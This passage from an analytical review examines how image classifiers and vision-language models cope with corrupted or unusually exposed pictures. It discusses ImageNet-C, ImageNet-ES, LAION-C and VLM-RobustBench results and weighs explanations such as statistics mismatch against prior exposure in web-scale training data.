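| Further training | Originals | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping only | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
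| Added changes of colour and tone | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Added DeepAugment and AugMix as well | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Cropping and flipping, half real camera pictures | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| All of these together | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Adding DeepAugment and AugMix to training raised accuracy by almost 6 points on ImageNet-C but lowered it slightly on the real camera pictures of ImageNet-ES. Training on real camera pictures raised accuracy by 6 points on ImageNet-ES and by less than 1 on ImageNet-C. Each kind of training helped mainly with the kind of change it included, as one would expect if the failures come from a mismatch between the statistics of the training and test images.

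This experiment used photographs matching only 1,000 original images, whereas the released network in the earlier table was trained on altered versions of the whole ImageNet training set. Brief training on a few images may make a network more tolerant of particular distortions, while long training on many may change its features more deeply. This is a guess, because no comparison in these two studies varies only the amount of training.

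### The same object at another exposure

For each object, Baek and colleagues selected the one of 27 photographs taken with manual camera settings on which the network was most confident, without using the true label. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 32.1% with automatic exposure to 78.6%, not far below its 86.0% on the originals. The object, its pose, its background and the network's weights were the same in both cases.

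For those pictures, ResNet-50 had therefore learned enough about the class to recognise the object, and whether it did so depended on the exposure. That fits the statistics mismatch explanation well. It doesn't quite rule out that the network relies on weak cues, since a texture it uses might be visible at one exposure and washed out at another.

The same procedure worked less well on the printed pictures of ImageNet-ES Diverse, where it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.6% to 43.3%. If someone who knew the labels picked the best of the 27 photographs each time, accuracy would still reach only 63.1%, and some of those answers would be correct by chance because the network had 27 tries. Either the printed pictures lost more information or they differ from the training pictures in ways that no camera setting can correct.

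The best exposure for a network is not always the best one for a person. Both studies report that networks sometimes did well on photographs that looked too dark or too pale to make out, and badly on ones that looked fine. On some of the printed pictures, the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 64 to 67% at exposures that may make the photographs hard for people to read, and 20 to 49% with automatic exposure or settings suited to human eyes. The researchers judged how readable the photographs were by looking at examples, and did not measure how many objects people could name.

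If a simple shift in means and variances caused these failures, re-estimating a network's normalization statistics should repair them. Baek and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 on pictures taken with automatic exposure. Mixing stored and new statistics, as Schneider and colleagues had done, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 39.2% to 34.2% but raised it on ImageNet-ES Diverse from 13.1% to 20.0%. For EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, mixing lowered accuracy on the printed pictures from 19.9% to 17.5%. Using only the new statistics did worse in every case. The correction therefore recovered little or nothing here, although it had recovered more than half of the loss in moderate synthetic fog. Part of the reason may be that overexposure clips bright regions, as frost does. The correction would also fail if the batches mixed pictures taken under different lamps, as it did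 when Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions.

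## Models trained on web-scale data

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to test networks on changes that were new to them. But many current models have learned from hundreds of millions or billions of web pictures, which include foggy landscapes, blurred snapshots and heavily compressed files. When such a model recognises a dog in artificial fog, it may have a sounder grasp of dogs, or it may just have seen many foggy pictures in training. Both explanations predict the same high score, so the score isn't evidence for one over the other.

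If anything, errors by models trained on web-scale data are more informative than errors by earlier models. When a model has seen plenty of fog in training and still fails in it, unfamiliar image statistics are a less likely cause. The correction experiments are consistent with this, because re-estimating means and variances did not help the networks pre-trained on Instagram pictures.

### Fog and blur in the training data

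In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web images with captions, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related ideas. They easily found similar pictures for all four groups of corruptions. The search shows that such pictures exist, but not how common they are or how much models learn from them. A few may be enough for a model to learn from, as they were for impulse noise in Mintun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment.

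*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) directly tests whether prior exposure to similar pictures explains CLIP's performance on benchmarks originally made for ImageNet networks. The researchers removed the web pictures that were more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's own pictures are, then trained CLIP models on the rest. These models lost no significant performance and still generalised far better than ImageNet networks of matched performance, so similarity to the test pictures can't fully explain CLIP's success.

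Li and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that web data overlap with benchmarks of unusual styles. The two claims are compatible because the overlap can exist without being necessary for a high score. The experiment also does not rule out a broader kind of familiarity. Removing the pictures closest to a foggy dog may leave thousands of foggy bridges, from which a model can still learn how fog changes a picture. Testing this would require removing every foggy picture, whatever it shows, and retraining the model.

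### CLIP and natural variation

Training on many foggy photographs should not help a model recognise a chair from an odd angle. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) tests how well CLIP models handle ten kinds of natural variation in ImageNet's validation photographs, including pose, lighting and background. It covers 32 models with further training on ImageNet and 51 "zero-shot" models without it. CLIP models were generally more robust than ImageNet classifiers to six of the ten kinds of variation, but could be less robust to others, such as pose. Their robustness also depended on the choice of training data.

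*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) cites this line of work by Tu and colleagues as a test of 84 CLIP models under "ten corruption types". That description is misleading because the ten factors are differences between ordinary photographs, not corruptions added by a program.

CLIP's gains did not extend to pose, which suggests that web training gave it a narrower benefit than a better general grasp of object classes. But the ImageNet classifiers had an advantage on pose, because they trained on photographs from the same source as the test pictures and had probably seen objects in similar poses.

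The extended version of the study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), adds 3D corruptions. CLIP models with convolutional image encoders were more stable under these than those with transformer encoders. Better selection of the training data made the transformer versions more robust, so robustness depends on more than the number of web images.

### Six artificial distortions

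Li and colleagues built LAION-C from distortions they expected to be rare even on the web. They started with 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs in 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and tool. They applied six distortions to each photograph at five intensities, which produced 131,040 test pictures.

| Distortion | What the program does | Mildest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
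| Glitched | Shifts rectangular regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart | 4 to 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short line segments in the local average colour | 224 to 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | Scatters overlapping squares, circles and stars over the picture | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Scatters small pieces of other photographs over the picture | 100 to 1,200 pieces |
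| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 by 14 grid | Changes of 50 to as much as 255 brightness levels |

(The paper's text treats the mosaic numbers as tiles per side, but its table calls them tile sizes, and only that reading makes the pictures harder at each step.)

These distortions test reliance on local cues more directly than fog does. Mosaics and stickers add misleading detail from other pictures, so a model has to use the whole picture to classify it correctly. The glitches and vertical lines destroy texture.

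### How unfamiliar the distortions are

Li and colleagues argue that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is, based on a search for examples, the difficulty of the pictures, and a distance between image features.

The search is the weakest evidence, because the paper describes it only for ImageNet-C's corruptions and not for its own distortions. Photographic mosaics and glitch art are established styles, and a public tool for making glitched pictures inspired the paper's program.

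The feature distance is better evidence, because it does not depend on how many pictures a model gets right. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features that a neural network computes for two collections of pictures:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big).$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of the two collections, $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the features vary together, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With features from a CLIP network, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C was about 40 from it.

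The FID compares whole collections, however. If one web picture in a thousand were a mosaic, a test set of mosaics would still be far from the web collection on average, yet a model trained on 400 million pictures would have seen 400,000 mosaics. Mintun and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest training examples for this reason. LAION-C also contains only 16 broad categories, so its subject matter may account for part of the FID.

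The same models score much lower on LAION-C than on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, and Li and colleagues infer that LAION-C is probably less familiar to them. They reason that models that solve a test set almost perfectly either generalise very well or have seen similar pictures.

Treating low scores as evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar to the models is largely circular. Li and colleagues chose complex distortions because current models coped well with simpler ones, and set the strongest intensity so that either people or a medium-sized transformer performed at chance. The low scores therefore follow partly from the design. Images can also be hard to classify for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Plain grey rectangles, for example, are common on the web, but nobody can classify one.

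A distortion in LAION-C can also be unfamiliar without being difficult. One transformer trained with CLIP's method scored 98.6% on the luminance checkerboard, which is as artificial as the other distortions. If low accuracy is evidence that a distortion is unfamiliar, this score should be evidence that the checkerboard is familiar to the model. That reasoning would also undermine the paper's main finding, because a high score on LAION-C would be a sign of familiarity instead of generalisation. The evidence that the distortions are new has to come from their design and the feature distance.

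### What ImageNet-C scores still predict

Li and colleagues also compared 40 models that scored at least 60% on the full ImageNet-C. The models' rankings on the two benchmarks had a Kendall's tau of 0.66, which means that, ignoring ties, 83% of model pairs came in the same order on both.

Li and colleagues stress the disagreement, but the agreement suggests that ImageNet-C scores reflect something more general than exposure to its corruptions. A model that had only become used to fog, blur and compression would have no advantage on mosaics. The more general factor could be ordinary accuracy, though, since a model that is better at everything will rank higher on both.

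Accuracy on clean pictures doesn't fully explain accuracy on corrupted ones. A medium-sized transformer trained on LAION's two billion pictures was 85.4% accurate on clean ImageNet photographs and 36.4% accurate on LAION-C. A transformer of the same size trained on ImageNet-21K, a much smaller collection, scored 85.5% and 47.1%. The better result therefore didn't require web-scale data, and training on such data didn't guarantee it. The second model also divides pictures into smaller patches, which may partly explain its better result.

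### Whether the pictures can be classified

Low scores on LAION-C could just mean that the distortions destroyed the information needed to identify the objects. To check, Li and colleagues took ViT-H, a very large transformer trained on LAION and then on ImageNet, and trained it further on over 336,000 distorted photographs. The table shows its accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 6.25%.

| Distortion | Before | After | After, strongest intensity |
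|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 47.7 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 90.0 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 93.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 92.5 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 73.7 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 14.3 |

Average accuracy rose from about 57% to 88%. The model had scored 99.8% on the undistorted photographs, so information loss can explain at most 12 points of the original 43-point drop. The strongest stickers are an exception, because they may well have hidden nearly all the usable evidence.

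The size of the improvement is uncertain for two distortions. The paper gives average scores before the extra training of 64% for geometric shapes and 25% for stickers, but its second table, which breaks the results down by intensity, implies 12% and 45%. The high scores after training still show that the pictures can be classified.

Geometric shapes covered 62% of the object at the mildest intensity and 93% at the strongest, and stickers covered a similar share. The retrained model could have learned to rely on whatever background remained, so its results do not show that the object itself was still recognisable. Li and colleagues think the model probably used different features from the ones people use, and they present the experiment only as a measure of how much learnable evidence was left.

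### People and models on LAION-C

Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, far longer than the 200 milliseconds of earlier experiments, and then had two seconds to choose a category. They practised on clean pictures and on distortions that did not appear in the main test. Li and colleagues compared the participants with 58 vision models and with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024. The table gives accuracy in percent, as published in 2025.

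| Distortion | Average person | Best person | ResNet-50 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | EVA02-L | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 28.0 | 34.9 | 42.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 18.8 | 37.0 | 45.4 | 58.2 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 20.8 | 46.2 | 65.1 | 78.2 | 70.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 23.4 | 84.4 | 80.1 | 93.6 | 97.2 |
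| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 21.2 | 60.9 | 54.2 | 76.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 7.0 | 38.1 | 36.5 | 40.6 | 53.4 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 19.9 | 50.2 | 54.1 | 66.8 | 67.5 |

Overall, the two EVA transformers beat the "best person" score of 55.2% by more than 11 points. That score combines the best results of different people, because each person saw only two of the distortions.

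The models' lead comes entirely from three distortions: the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. EVA-G averaged 77% on these, compared with 47% for the best-performing people. On mosaics, vertical lines and glitches, EVA02-L averaged 63% and the best-performing people 64%. People beat every model on the strongest vertical lines.

Li and colleagues suggest that the EVA models do well on partly hidden objects because they were trained partly to predict the hidden parts of pictures. If so, the shapes and stickers were less new to them than the images' distance from web data implies. But this explanation doesn't fit BEiT-v2-L, which also learned by filling in hidden parts. It scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on shapes, although both hide about as much of the object.

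At high intensities, stickers cover so much of the object that Li and colleagues think some models recognise the background instead. A model that identifies a boat from the water visible between the stickers has used real evidence, but its success doesn't show much about its grasp of boats.

Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same pictures. Between models and people, it ranged from 0 to 0.4 according to the paper's text, but from 0.15 to 0.45 according to a figure caption. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

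Low agreement is partly unavoidable, however. On the checkerboard, EVA-G was right 97% of the time and the average person 53%, a gap so wide that error consistency can't exceed about 0.06. Mixing easy and hard pictures in one calculation raises error consistency, because two observers who both succeed on mild distortions and fail on strong ones will agree more than chance predicts, even if they use different cues.

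When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini to explain their answers, the models often described things that were not in the picture. GPT-4o's errors on stickers typically followed what the stickers showed. In one example, it called a mosaic of a fruit a butterfly, explaining that many of the tiles seemed to show butterflies. Such errors follow a misleading local cue, which fits semantic fragility. But the tiles are pieces of real photographs, so the answer may have had some basis. A model's explanation also may not reflect how it reached its answer.

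Together, the results make it unlikely that exposure to fog and blur alone explains all of the progress since ResNet-50. Li and colleagues go further and write that models no longer depend on a single strategy that fails when one cue is distorted. But BEiT-v2-L scores near chance on shapes, which suggests that some strong models still have such weaknesses.

### Vision-language models under 133 alterations

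Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, so a corruption can affect much more than whether they name an object correctly. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested eleven open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. They applied 42 corruptions at three severities and seven changes with no severity levels, such as flipping the picture, for a total of 133 settings. The main results, published in March 2026, cover the nine models that answer without first writing out their reasoning.

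The questions came from two multiple-choice tests. Most MMBench questions are about what a picture shows, while MMMU-Pro has harder questions from many academic subjects. With clean pictures, the models got 85 to 91% of the MMBench questions right. The table gives each model family's average loss of accuracy on MMBench, in percentage points.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 | Molmo2 |
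|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur, low severity | 7.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 | 6.9 |
| Glass blur, high | 4.1 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Upsampling, high | 28.7 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 33.5 |
| Elastic distortion, high | 25.3 | 26.3 | 23.5 | 24.7 |
| Zoom blur, high | 10.9 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Shot noise, high | 5.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 5.6 |

The mildest glass blur lowered the nine models' scores by about 8 points on average. Upsampling caused the largest single drop, 34 points, in one of the Molmo2 models.

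Glass blur did less harm as it became more severe. ImageNet-C's version swaps neighbouring pixels and then blurs the result. If Saxena and colleagues' version works the same way, stronger blurring would smooth over the scrambled pixels. The picture would look worse to a person but contain less of the fine disorder that causes a model to make errors. That would be a clear case of statistics mismatch, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

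### Fog and frost in VLM-RobustBench

The paper does not give separate losses for fog and frost, but it lists the five corruptions that lower each model's score the most. Neither fog nor frost is among them for any of the nine models, at any severity, on either test. At high severity on MMBench, neither therefore lowers any model's score by more than 12.7 points, or Qwen3-VL-30B's by more than 5.7. At low severity, the limit is 2.8 points.

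The paper describes the fog and frost settings of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 as opacities. Fog with a literal opacity of 1 would hide the picture completely, so a model would have to guess from the question and its score would fall by about 47 points. The strongest fog must therefore have let much of the picture through.

Saxena and colleagues also give an mCE for the weather group (fog, frost, snow, rain and spatter), scaled so that Gemma 3, rather than AlexNet, scores 100. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 64.0, meaning it made about 64% as many errors as Gemma on these images. It made 63% as many on clean images, so its advantage over Gemma was about the same in both cases.

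### "Semantically strong but spatially fragile"

Saxena and colleagues conclude that current models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile", though their own figures only partly support this. They suspect that the models are spatially fragile because they divide images into patches, and geometric changes and resampling disturb the patterns within each patch. They did not test this explanation.

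Some spatial changes did comparatively little harm. Rotation, shearing and changes of perspective were not among the five worst corruptions for any model on MMBench, even at high severity. Inverting the colours and adding shot noise leave every object in place, but inversion lowered scores by 10.1 points on average, and strong shot noise lowered those of InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 by more than 12. Nine spatial or resampling changes accounted for 65.5% of the losses above 10 points on MMBench, and other corruptions accounted for the rest.

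The 34-point loss may also be due to missing information. Upsampling enlarges the picture by a factor of up to six. If the program keeps only an area of the original size, as little as 1/36 of the scene remains. Enlarging the whole picture would remove nothing, and a model that shrinks large pictures to fit its input would receive almost the original again. Cropping is the more likely explanation because the loss is so large. The four families lost only 5 to 10 points when pictures were reduced to 15% of their original size, which does remove fine detail.

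Flipping a picture can also change the correct answer to a question about it. For example, mirroring a picture changes what is to the left of a car. The average losses of 6.9 points for horizontal flips and 10.3 points for vertical flips may therefore include some answers that were right for the flipped picture.

### Answers without a picture

A vision-language model can sometimes find the answer from the question and the options alone. Saxena and colleagues measured this by removing the pictures. The average accuracy of the nine models fell by 46.7 points on MMBench, from about 88% to 41%, but by only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, from 36% to 24%. They therefore express the effect of a corruption as a share of what the picture contributes:

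$$\mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{no image}}}\times100\%.$$

Measured by relative corruption error (RCE), mild glass blur removed about 17% of the picture's contribution to the models' scores on MMBench and nearly half of it on MMMU-Pro. The models seem more robust on MMMU-Pro if only the raw drop in score is compared, since they lost 5.5 points there and 8.1 on MMBench.

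A model that hardly uses pictures will look robust to any alteration of them, and Qwen3-VL-4B is the extreme case. Pictures added only 7.1 points to its MMMU-Pro score, and it scored higher under 74% of the alterations than on clean pictures.

Models that rely more on pictures can lose more accuracy when the pictures are corrupted. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before answering got 50.0% of the MMMU-Pro questions right, compared with 35.2% for the version that answers directly, but its largest loss was 23.1 points, compared with 9.0. Stable accuracy on questions that a model can answer without the picture is therefore not evidence of semantic strength. On MMBench, where the answers depend heavily on the pictures, Qwen3-VL lost only 0.3 points under the strongest JPEG compression. This is stronger evidence, but familiarity explains the result equally well because JPEG files are so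 common on the web.

### Results from August and October 2026

Tests of the newest models have so far been narrower. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026), published in August, reports results for seven models on science and mathematics questions with blurred, faded, cropped or rotated pictures. The table gives percentage accuracy on a set of chemistry questions.

| Model | Clean | Average over corruptions |
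|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0 | 53.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 39.4 | 39.4 |

These scores are weak evidence about the models' vision. On a second chemistry test, Claude Opus 4.7 got 0% of the questions right with clean pictures but averaged 13.6% when parts of the pictures were missing. Rehman and Shafique got 0% again in repeated runs and reject a software error as the cause, but an interaction between the model and the answer format could still explain the score. LLaVA-NeXT's unchanged score may mean that it answered without using the pictures. Running the test without pictures would have shown whether it did.

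In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (October 2026), Lee, O'Neill and colleagues connected GLM-5.3, a language model without vision, to an existing image encoder through a small trained network, leaving the language model and encoder unchanged. The combined system answered 62.9% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly with pictures and 41.9% without them. Moderate changes in noise, brightness and colour saturation caused no clear overall loss.

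Lee and colleagues used 180 questions to select two severe corruptions and tested them on the other 1,550. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.0, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, lowered the score by 21.4 points, about as much as removing the pictures. Multiplying the brightness by twelve lowered it by 17.5. Both corruptions destroy much of the information in a picture. The noise turns about 62% of mid-grey pixels completely black or white, and the brightness change makes any pixel above a twelfth of full brightness white. The losses are therefore little evidence of how well the system understands what it sees.

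Neither study tested fog or frost. The limits from March 2026 apply to models with at most 30 billion parameters, and larger models could do better or worse.
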